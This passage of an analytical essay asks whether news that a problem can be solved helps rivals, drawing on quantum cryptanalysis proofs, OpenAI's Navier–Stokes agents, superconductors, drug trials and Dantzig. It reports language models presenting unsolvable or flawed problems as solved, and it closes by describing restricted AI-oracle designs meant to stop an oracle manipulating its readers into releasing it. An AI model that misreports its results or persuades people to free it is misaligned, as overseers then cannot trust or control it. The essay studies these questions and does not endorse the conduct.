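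Some people doubted that there was much of a secret to keep. Two days after the announcement, Simon (2026) asked a mailing list of specialists, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, whether anyone had reviewed the claim independently, since he usually doubted attacks whose details were missing. Marcel Tiepelt replied that the figures were not so surprising, because other researchers had published savings of a similar size for RSA, another widely used cipher. Jeffrey Burdges, who said this wasn't his field, argued that a well-funded attacker could always hire people who would eventually reproduce the result.

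### A forged yes

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures than Google's on every measure. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking software accepted it.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a forged circuit that was supposed to do without the most resource-intensive gates but actually used almost six million of them. The forgery passed because the program behind Google's proofs contained mistakes. One meant that the program could fail to count those gates, and another let it accept operations that no quantum computer could perform. Google has since corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says the mistakes do not affect Google's scientific claims.

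In the terms of the earlier models, a cryptographic yes is at most as reliable as the software that produces it. Any specialist would have dismissed a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but a more careful forger could have chosen believable figures to frighten investors or to send a rival looking for a circuit that didn't exist. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs replace trust in scientists with trust in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Babbush and colleagues point out that their proofs rely on elliptic curves, so the quantum computer they warn about could forge them.

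The forger also got a clue from the sizes of Google's circuits. The step that used the most resources in earlier designs was a kind of division. One well-known way of doing it takes 512 extra qubits, and Google's totals were too small to include them. If Google had started from that approach, it must have found a way to avoid them. He could not tell how, but within two weeks he had a good idea of where to look, using only the published totals and the older literature.

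### Two months later

On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits about the same size as Google's, along with their design and code. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
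|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Gidney congratulated him the same day and wrote that he and his colleagues had not expected the proofs to survive the year. He thinks such proofs will generally fail to protect a secret. Announcing that you have a solution and won't share it attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He argues that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, and cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he took them for homework. A proof also shows criminals or governments whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney now thinks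 his group should simply publish.

Publicity and the danger of threats come from making an announcement, so neither would follow if a rival learned of an oracle's yes through a quiet leak. Only the remark about Dantzig concerns the effect of knowing just that something is possible. Gidney adds that the hard part is often knowing to work on a problem at all. The Google case supports this claim about where people direct their effort better than it supports the idea that an oracle's yes makes the work itself easier.

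### The clue in Google's earlier papers

The main reason to doubt that the announcement led to the reproduction is that Google had already published the key technique. About four months before the proofs, members of the group had explained a new way to save qubits in a calculation used in both point addition and a quite different quantum algorithm. Gidney says they knew that anyone could uncover the secret by reading their earlier papers and putting "two and two together". Schrottenloher credits the main idea of his circuits to one of those papers. So he did not have to work out the method from the announcement alone, and may have learned from Google only that a published technique would work well on this problem.

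The dates are suggestive but don't establish how much the announcement helped. Google kept quiet for roughly ten months after Gidney found the saving, and the technique was in print for about the last four. Nobody published a matching circuit during that time. Somebody did within 62 days of the announcement, as we would expect if it had directed him to the right technique. But turning an idea into tested circuits and a paper takes months, and a reader who started in February without any hint could have finished on the same day. The dates would fit just as well if the field needed six months on average to apply a new technique to elliptic curves.

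Other people were certainly working on the problem already. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues on more efficient arithmetic for the same kind of attack. The preprint came out only days after Google's paper, too soon for Google's paper to have prompted the work.

The announcement also identified the people who had the answer, which cryptography could not hide because their names were on the paper. Anyone who wanted to know how they had done it could start with what they had written recently, while someone who received the same answer anonymously would have had to search the whole literature. During the war, Georgi Flerov had less information, since his only clue was that famous names were missing from the journals.

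Google's announcement probably shortened the wait by some weeks or months by showing specialists where a published technique would work, but this case is far too little evidence for Wiener's claim. Nobody can tell from one reproduction how long a specialist would have taken if they had known the result was possible but had never seen the technique.

### An open contest

The publicity brought in more people. Gidney describes an open contest to design better point-addition circuits as a direct consequence of Google's paper. The contest began at about the time Schrottenloher's paper was published, and *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Entrants tried to lower the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of gates. An automatic checker tested each entry, and successful ones went into a public repository for others to improve. More than a hundred people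 took part, using AI agents to write and test code.

The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July, the best entry used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million gates, cutting the score by 86% to 1.5 billion. Google's circuit with the fewest gates scores almost exactly twice that. Later entries reached 1.26 billion, and a separate one used only 813 qubits.

The comparison somewhat overstates the contest's result, because one of the two points in the contest's addition is an ordinary known value, whereas an attack has to handle many possible values at once. When Long and colleagues adapted their best circuit to handle many values, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates and failed on about 0.2% of 100,000 random inputs. The qubit and gate counts are still below Google's, but Long and colleagues decline to claim a formal victory because the two teams counted resources under different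 rules.

Google's announcement that it could be done explains only part of this progress. It helped attract entrants to the contest, but they then worked from a published method. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, traces the contest's central design to Google's earlier work. Entrants adopted the design after Schrottenloher had shown how to use it on elliptic curves. The contest was also not a rival's reaction, since Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both Google's paper and the contest report.

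By November, an openly published design for the whole attack needed 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates, little more than half the gates in Google's comparable version. Public work had taken eight months to overtake the secret design by a wide margin. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from the published design and look for ways to split the attack into smaller runs. The harm remains hypothetical because no existing quantum computer can run any of these circuits.

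### A rumour about the Millennium Prize Problems

On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set a new, unreleased AI model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. About 88 hours later, it had a claimed solution to one of them.

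The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

OpenAI used thousands of agents, copies of the model that could run code, read stored web pages and send each other messages. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down, so OpenAI did not need to know beforehand which was true. OpenAI also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was their best chance and moved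 agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

The attempt cost a lot for mathematics but little for a large company. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". According to Live Science, they also said a customer would have had to pay $15 million for a similar effort.

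The rumour was inaccurate. OpenAI later connected it with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with a smooth outside force. Mathematicians saw that as a step towards Navier–Stokes, but it is not a Millennium problem. OpenAI's agents found their own proof on 5 September, and the computer check finished the next day. The company says it contacted the two men only after that, and then learned what they had solved. By its own account, it had started a costly project partly because a mistaken rumour suggested the problem could be solved, and the project succeeded anyway.

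A rival needs little confidence to act when an attempt is cheap. In the earlier example, a full effort cost 30 and the commitment threshold was 0.375. If the effort cost only 1, the threshold would be 0.0125. A rival that put the chance of feasibility at 1% would then go ahead after hearing a rumour that was only about 25% likelier to circulate if the thing was feasible than if it wasn't. Almost any gossip from a well-informed source would be enough.

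But a rival with such a low threshold for trying may well be about to start anyway. OpenAI's other stated reason for the attempt was the new model's performance, and that model had been in training only since 28 August. A company with a much stronger model and a list of famous unsolved problems would probably have tried them soon. The rumour may only have brought the attempt forward by a few days or weeks, or led OpenAI to put more agents on it.

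Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suspects that OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model. He asks whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to solve the problem first. He sees the same thing happening in computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had recently argued that a rumour of a bug is enough, because anyone who hears it can send AI agents to find the bug. Such a search takes little money and no rare expertise, unlike building a uranium factory in response to a report.

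### What reached OpenAI

Buckmaster disputes that OpenAI worked independently of him and Alpöge. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports his allegation that the company learned of their progress and adopted the same method. The pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, making heavy use of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. In a passage that Willison quotes, Buckmaster writes that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after information about their work reached the company. He had also asked whether the model had trained on their sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

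OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It also argued that the proofs differ significantly, because its own Euler result needs no outside force. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

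How much the rumour gave away depends on how detailed it was. If OpenAI's researchers heard only that somebody had solved two famous problems, they learned only that such problems could be solved. If they also heard Buckmaster's name, they could have guessed that the work was about fluids and which line of research it followed. OpenAI says it realised only later whom the rumour concerned. Its decision to try every open problem fits that account, because it would have had less reason to spread its agents so widely if it had already known the subject.

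Howlett reports, however, that OpenAI's final proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI may not have got the method from them, since two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed it first. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to theirs and Fan Zheng's, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. As in the Google case, the main ingredient was available to anyone who knew which problem to apply it to. If the pair's drafts helped improve the model, OpenAI also received some of the method, even if none of its staff read them.

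Mathematicians are still examining the result. OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released.

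OpenAI has since made its own half-secret announcement, saying on 26 October that a model had solved the first part of another Millennium problem. The problem concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, a theory of subatomic forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee has published the roughly one million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof.

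The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten considers Balaban's approach very complex but sees no obvious obstacle in it, and he believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he's right, the problem stayed open because few people were willing to do the work, and a reliable answer thirty years ago that it could be solved could have persuaded more people to try.

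### The superconductor of 1987

An older case comes from physics. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero) in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. That was higher than anyone had achieved before, and laboratories around the world began to replace the elements in the oxide with similar ones.

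At the end of January 1987, Maw-Kuen Wu's group in Alabama, working with Paul Chu at the University of Houston, found an oxide that was superconducting above 90 kelvin. This mattered in practice because liquid nitrogen, which is cheap, can cool a material to 77 kelvin. Chu announced the discovery on 16 February but kept the composition secret until the paper came out in *Physical Review Letters* on 2 March.

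Two other groups had the answer before then. A Beijing journal received a paper by Zhao Zhongxian and colleagues on 21 February, and the *People's Daily* named the elements on the 25th. In Tokyo, Shinobu Hikami and colleagues submitted theirs on 23 February. Both groups had replaced lanthanum with yttrium, as Wu and Chu had. The two papers came five and seven days after Chu's announcement.

Both groups already knew the IBM material on 16 February, and yttrium was an obvious substitute for lanthanum because the two are chemically similar. A laboratory could mix, bake and test a new sample within days, so a group already working through the substitutes might have tried yttrium that week without hearing about Houston. Chu's announcement gave such a group a good reason to work faster and to keep searching after reaching 40 or 50 kelvin.

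The manuscript that Chu submitted had the symbol for ytterbium (Yb) in place of the one for yttrium (Y). He corrected it shortly before publication and said it was a typing mistake, though some colleagues suspected a trap. Rumours about ytterbium spread before the paper appeared, so the manuscript's contents had evidently leaked. If the groups in Beijing and Tokyo had copied from the manuscript, they would probably have reported ytterbium. Their use of yttrium suggests that they found it themselves, although they could have heard a more accurate rumour.

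### How quickly others followed

The delays in these three cases were days or months, while France spent years searching for a hydrogen bomb after everybody knew that one was possible. The difference probably has less to do with the quality of the confirmation than with how hard it is to test an idea. A chemist can test another oxide, and a programmer another circuit, without needing a government to provide a factory. In all three cases, people working on related problems also had the skills and most of the method.

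Three quick successes don't show how quickly others usually follow, because people remember the fast reproductions. An announcement that nobody managed to reproduce for ten years would rarely be discussed as an example of a kept secret, and nobody has collected such cases.

| Case | What the news revealed | What leaked or was already public | Delay | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's circuits, 2026 | That circuits of stated size existed, and who had them | The key technique, in Google's own earlier paper | 62 days to circuits of similar size | A specialist might have applied the technique without the announcement |
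| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | A rumour, inaccurate, that two Millennium problems had solutions | The general approach, in earlier papers; what else reached OpenAI is in dispute | About 88 hours from launch to a claimed proof | A new and much stronger model that OpenAI might have tried on the problem anyway |
| Superconductor, 1987 | That a material worked above 90 kelvin | The IBM material; rumours that named the wrong element | 5 days (Beijing) and 7 days (Tokyo) to a submitted paper | Both groups could reach yttrium by an obvious substitution |

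## Experiments and statistics on knowing that a problem can be solved

The Google, OpenAI and Houston stories all lack a comparison group of equally able people who worked on the same problem without hearing the news. An experiment can create one by choosing at random who hears the news. Statistics on many rival projects can sometimes serve the same purpose. Both kinds of evidence exist, but most of it addresses slightly different questions.

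### Puzzles and persistence

The simplest experiment would give two groups of people the same puzzle, tell only one group that it has a solution, and compare how long people in each group try and how many succeed. This would be cheap to run, but no experiment making exactly this comparison is well known, and possibly none has been done.

Psychologists also study persistence with a common test in which people try to trace figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. At least one figure is impossible to trace this way, and the experimenter times how long people keep trying. Everyone believes that all the figures are possible, so the test measures how long people persist after a false yes, but not how much sooner they would have quit without it.

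Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017), in *On the prospect of knowing*, came a little closer to testing the effect of knowing that a problem can be solved. In four experiments, they gave students at a large Canadian university anagrams with several solutions each. Some students knew that they would see the answers once they gave up, and the others got no answers. The prospect of seeing the answers could make students give up sooner.

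Both groups could assume that the anagrams had solutions, so these experiments don't measure the effect of a bare yes. They do suggest that a yes might sometimes slow a rival down. A government that hears that a weapon is possible, and expects its spies to deliver the design next year, may prefer to wait. But a government that waits may face an armed enemy in the meantime, whereas a student loses nothing by giving up on an anagram.

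### Language models usually assume there is an answer

Researchers can run the same test on language models thousands of times, but as in experiments on people, the subject tends to assume that a problem set by an examiner has an answer.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on elementary-school problems, including some altered to have no solution. Without extra help, the models usually made up an answer to the unsolvable problems, and none scored above 15% on them. One version of GPT-4o scored about 6%, which rose to 47% when the prompt included both a corrective instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem. DeepSeek-R1 kept making up answers even with both additions.

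Those models are now well out of date, but some newer ones have a similar weakness. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs sound engineering problems with flawed versions that have no valid solution, and reports that a model can notice the flaw and still present the problem as solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a comparison on 17 pairs, Opus 5 rejected the flawed version and Opus 4.8 did not in 13 pairs, and the reverse happened in one.

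Small changes to the request also matter. In a test of five models on nine pairs of problems, each pair with a sound and a flawed version, an instruction to check the problem led models to solve the sound version and reject the flawed one in 40 of 45 cases. Changing only the status field that the models filled in with their answers led them to do so in 38 cases.

Both papers study the effect of warning a model that a problem may be impossible. No published study seems to test the reverse, by telling some models truthfully that a hard problem has a solution, or that somebody has already solved it, and telling others nothing. Such a study might find no effect, because a model that already treats every problem as solvable has no reason to act differently when told that this one is. A yes could still affect governments, which often doubt that a problem can be solved, and the people who pay for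 a model's work, who can have the same doubts. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI's staff heard the rumour and decided to launch the agents.

Even a model that never gives up could benefit from being told whether a conjecture is true. Like the French after the British hint, it could stop working on the wrong approach. This might save little effort, since a failed proof attempt may show where to look for a counterexample.

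### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A good experiment would need people who are unsure whether a puzzle has a solution. The experimenter could prepare a collection in which half the puzzles are solvable, and tell all the participants so. One group would also learn which puzzles are solvable. The experimenter would then compare the two groups' results on those puzzles.

The experimenter would also have to separate persistence from speed. Half of each group could be free to quit at any time, while the other half would have to keep working for, say, thirty minutes. In the economists' model of experimentation, being told that a puzzle can be solved helps only by keeping people from giving up, so the informed group should solve more puzzles when people are free to quit, but the two groups should do equally well when nobody can.

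Wiener's claim leads to a different prediction. If knowing that an answer exists takes a scientist halfway to it, and this means halving the average time needed, the informed group should do better even when nobody can quit. Suppose half of the uninformed people solve a puzzle within the thirty minutes. If the chance of solving it stays the same from minute to minute, halving the average time would raise that share to three quarters. With about 60 people in each group and one puzzle each, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 50% to 60%, with the same probability would take nearly 400 people in each group.

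A third group could hear both that each puzzle has a solution and how long it usually takes to solve. If this group persisted much longer than people who had heard only that a solution existed, that would support the suspicion that the news of Hiroshima mattered more for what it revealed about the effort a bomb required than for showing that one could be built.

The version for language models would limit each model's computation instead of its working time. It should use problems that people solved only after the model's training ended. Otherwise, telling the model that somebody has already solved the problem might prompt it to recall the published solution, and the experiment would measure memory.

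Even a clear result would apply only partly to governments. A student risks only half an hour on a puzzle and doesn't need a factory to solve it. The experiment could test Wiener's claim about how scientists think, but it couldn't show how a finance minister would respond to the same news.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, tried to find out how much work remained for physicists who already knew that a nuclear bomb was possible. After 1945 nobody could repeat the Manhattan Project with physicists who didn't know this.

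American officials were then worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might be next to get the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes how the laboratory asked three physicists to design a nuclear bomb. The three had only recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, recounts the experiment using the laboratory's own reports.

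David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them the following March, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion that would affect a small country's foreign relations. They could read only unclassified publications, though the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical help.

The physicists could communicate only in writing with the committee that monitored them. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the reports, explained that the laboratory wanted to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The organisers evidently thought that a single involuntary reaction from an expert could help someone choose among several ideas, as a few words from a British source helped the French in 1967.

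The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and their design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned whether it would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore. By Dobson's account, Frank told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The laboratory never built the bomb, so this conclusion rests on the judgement of its weapons designers, who were well placed to make it.

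The three physicists compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who were far more numerous, included some of the best physicists in the world, and had a stronger motive. The three physicists had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built, and of a large literature on the relevant physics and engineering that had appeared since 1945. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages, because the physicists had both. It shows how much design work was left for people who already knew that a bomb was feasible, but not how long they would have taken if they hadn't known.

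The remaining work took surprisingly little effort, about three person-years according to the laboratory's reports, and a government in a hurry might have needed less. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that the leaders of a real Nth country might have cared more about quick results. However, Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

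Building a weapon also takes much more than a design. According to an appendix to the report, the plant to produce the nuclear material would cost an estimated $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. As in the Manhattan Project, most of the cost was for things other than the science.

The physicists considered their own design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one, much as Oppenheimer's committee had thought in 1949.

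The government kept nearly everything about the experiment secret, but Frank told his audiences that two facts were unclassified. The physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded. Anyone who heard this learned that a few talented newcomers could design an atomic bomb from a library, but not how. It is unknown whether any government acted on this information.

### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

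In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied how drug companies respond when a competitor's drug fails, using public records of when many projects stopped. He followed 10,639 projects, each a drug aimed at a particular disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients, and Krieger quotes a figure that only about 16% of projects that begin it reach approval in the United States.

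He measured the rate at which companies abandoned projects in the half-year after a competitor dropped a drug. He compared it with the rate for projects of the same age, aimed at the same disease, that had received no such news.

| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate of abandoning projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 18% |
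| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |
| Any of these, on average | Negligible |

When a competitor's drug for the same disease fails, the remaining companies have a larger share of the market left to them, which is a reason to continue. But when the failed drug also used the same mechanism, the bad news about the science outweighed this advantage. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing Incyte's failure as a reason, and Bristol-Myers closed three of its own trials.

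Two similar drugs may also fail at about the same time because neither works, even if neither company learned from the other. Krieger found no increase in abandoned projects during the nine months before a competitor's announcement, which is what one would expect if companies were reacting to the news. He got similar results when he repeated the analysis on projects that were less likely to be failing for their own reasons.

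The doubling was from a low base, since companies abandoned only about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. The most relevant kind of bad news raised this to about 2.5%, an increase of roughly one project in forty over half a year. Even so, Krieger estimates that companies would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials if they had learned nothing from each other's failures, and that they redirected more than two billion dollars in total.

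These figures are the best evidence that rivals change their decisions when they learn about feasibility, as the economists' models assume. The table also suggests that rivals respond mainly to news about their own approach, since companies testing one mechanism reacted little when a different mechanism failed against the same disease.

But Krieger measured the effect of a no, and a yes need not have an equal and opposite effect. Without any encouragement, companies drop only 1.2% of their phase II projects in a given quarter, so a yes could prevent at most those exits. It might have a much larger effect on companies that had stayed out because they doubted the mechanism, but they don't appear in his data. He also left out failures that came after a drug with the same mechanism had won approval for the disease, since by then nobody would take one failure as evidence that the mechanism doesn't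 work.

### Followers that had already started

When regulators approve the first drug of a new kind, everybody learns that the approach works. Similar drugs usually follow, and critics call them "me-too" drugs because they seem to copy a proven success. If the critics are right, there are many cases in which rivals entered a field because they had learned both that an approach worked and much of the method.

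DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, checked when companies began work on follow-on drugs. They identified 72 drug classes whose first member was approved in the United States between 1960 and 1998, and 235 later drugs in those classes approved by the end of 2003. For the later drugs with a known history, the table shows how many already existed when the first drug in their class was approved.

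| Approval of the first drug in the class | Followers that chemists had already made | Followers already tested in people | Years left for other followers to win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 34–44 |
| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 24–34 |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 19–24 |
| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 14–19 |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 9–14 |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 5–9 |

DiMasi and Paquette conclude that companies were racing each other, and that the winner's drug later became known as the breakthrough. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, added evidence from patent filings and reached the same conclusion. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2015), their research centre at Tufts University reported that in drug classes that began between 2005 and 2011, 90% of the later drugs had started human trials, or the American paperwork for them, before the first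 drug in the class was approved.

The highest percentages are less impressive than they look, because DiMasi and Paquette counted only approved drugs. They note that a drug takes 10 to 15 years on average to get from discovery to approval. A company that started from nothing after an approval in 1997 would hardly ever have had a drug on the market by 2003, so the followers in the last row must have started earlier. DiMasi and Paquette considered this problem but thought it unlikely to matter much, since a company has little reason to enter a class that already has several drugs.

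The centre's later figures suggest that it does matter. RAPS, a society for drug regulation professionals, reports that for all classes that began between 1998 and 2011, only 66% of the later drugs had entered human trials before the first approval. If the figure for 2005 to 2011 was 90%, the figure for 1998 to 2004 must have been below 66%. Yet the earlier study found 96% for 1995 to 1998. Companies may have changed their behaviour twice in fifteen years, or the two studies may have defined classes differently. A simpler explanation is that drugs that enter trials late take a long time to appear in the data, so the percentage always looks high for the most recent classes.

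The figures for the 1980s are more reliable, because late starters had at least 14 years to catch up. Even then, half to two thirds of the followers had been in human trials before the first approval, and nearly all had been synthesized. In the 1960s, two thirds of the followers had not yet been synthesized when the first drug was approved. Companies may well have been responding to a proven success, but they could learn the approved drug's chemical structure as well as the fact that it worked.

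Rivals hear about a promising drug long before it is approved, through patents, scientific papers and trial results. A company that was already testing a similar drug when the first was approved may have started because of that earlier news. The data show that most recent followers didn't wait for final proof, but not that they worked without any encouragement. The drug industry also had an interest in the conclusion, since its critics were accusing it of wasteful copying. The industry partly funded the Tufts centre, and its trade association helped to pay for DiMasi and Faden's paper.

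Still, approval dates alone can be misleading. The average time between the first and second drug approvals in a class fell from 8.2 years in the 1970s to 1.8 years in the late 1990s. The second company had usually begun long before the first one finished, so the shorter gap does not show that companies had learned to copy a success in under two years.

### Dantzig's homework

George Dantzig, Gidney's example, was a doctoral student at Berkeley in 1939. *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986) records his own account. He arrived late to a class given by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, saw two problems on the blackboard and copied them down, thinking they were homework. A few days later he apologised for taking so long, because they had seemed a little harder than usual. About six weeks after that, Neyman woke him one Sunday morning by banging on his door, eager to publish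 because Dantzig had solved two famous open problems.

The usual moral is that Dantzig would have become discouraged if he had known the problems were unsolved. It came from a minister who sat next to him on an aeroplane and later asked to use the story in a book on positive thinking, and Dantzig credited the minister with it in the interview. The moral may be right, but nobody tested it by giving the same problems to an equally good student and saying that they were unsolved.

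Dantzig also believed much more than that the problems could be solved. A student who thinks a problem is homework expects to finish it within days using methods from the course, so the belief includes an estimate of the effort and a hint about the method. His impression was also false, since Neyman had no solution to either problem and couldn't have known that a student could solve them.

At least one of the problems could be solved without mistaking it for homework. Abraham Wald, a leading statistician, proved the second result independently around 1950, and INFORMS News (2005) reports that he didn't know about Dantzig's solution until a journal referee pointed it out. Wald was preparing the proof for publication as new research, so he can't have thought it was homework. Dantzig also wasn't an ordinary student. His father had given him more than ten thousand geometry problems while he was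 at school, and he later invented linear programming, a planning method that is now standard in industry. Nobody has told the stories of any other students who mistook open problems for homework and failed to solve them.

### The four-minute mile

On 6 May 1954 the British medical student Roger Bannister ran a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds. In the popular version of the story, everyone had believed that a mile in under four minutes was impossible, and once Bannister had removed this mental barrier, many other runners did the same, 24 of them within a year by some accounts.

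The Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) gives the actual count of runners who broke four minutes for the mile. John Landy was the only runner besides Bannister to do it in the 1954 season. Three more did it in 1955, all in the same race, and the total reached ten within two and a half years. Three runners breaking four minutes in one race suggests fast conditions or strong competition that day at least as much as a change in what runners believed.

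Landy ran a mile in under four minutes less than seven weeks after Bannister, but he had been trying before Bannister succeeded. So had the American Wes Santee (CNN, 2023). Santee heard the same news and had a similar ambition, but he never broke four minutes.

The runners also probably didn't need convincing that a four-minute mile was possible. The previous record of 4 minutes 1.4 seconds had stood for nine years, and Bannister's time was less than 1% faster. According to Today I Found Out's *The Quest for the Four Minute Mile*, sportswriters speculated that nobody could run a mile in under four minutes, but runners thought the idea absurd. Bring Back the Mile's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017), a reprint of the same article about the myth, attributes the long wait for a new record to the Second World War, and the breakthrough to the return of competition and more modern training. Those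 changes would have helped Bannister's rivals even if he had not been the first to break four minutes.

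## What a restricted oracle's answer would still give away

No government has yet had to react to a rival's oracle, so the evidence has to come from bombs, drugs and mathematics. How well it applies to oracles depends partly on what restricting an oracle's answers can prevent.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, who described the one-word oracle, worked out two restricted designs. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of permitted answers, which leaves it little room to persuade a reader to release it. Its users should break a large question into small ones and check each answer before going on, because several oracles could otherwise each supply part of a dangerous message. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader and answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes.

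Both designs deal with an oracle that misleads people for its own goals. But even an oracle with no goals can give a true answer that helps a rival. A one-word answer is short enough for any list of permitted answers, and it can still push a rival past its commitment threshold. With the counterfactual design, the oracle's forecast also describes a world in which nobody read the answer. If a government asks whether any other country will build a certain weapon within ten years, the forecast leaves out any country that would start because of the answer.

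### Five answers about cost

A bare yes sets no limit on cost, as the comparison with Hiroshima showed, but a questioner can find the limit with a few more questions. Suppose a weapon could cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 trillion. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom, or about 16.6 doublings. The questioner can search it fastest by asking each time about the amount with equally many doublings above and below it. Each answer then halves the number of doublings left, so five answers narrow the range to about half a doubling.

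The table shows the five questions for a weapon that really costs $2 billion, about what the United States spent on the atomic bomb.

| "Can it be done for ...?" | Answer | The cost must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion | Yes | $10 million and $3.2 billion |
| $180 million | No | $180 million and $3.2 billion |
| $750 million | No | $750 million and $3.2 billion |
| $1.5 billion | No | $1.5 billion and $3.2 billion |
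| $2.2 billion | Yes | $1.5 billion and $2.2 billion |

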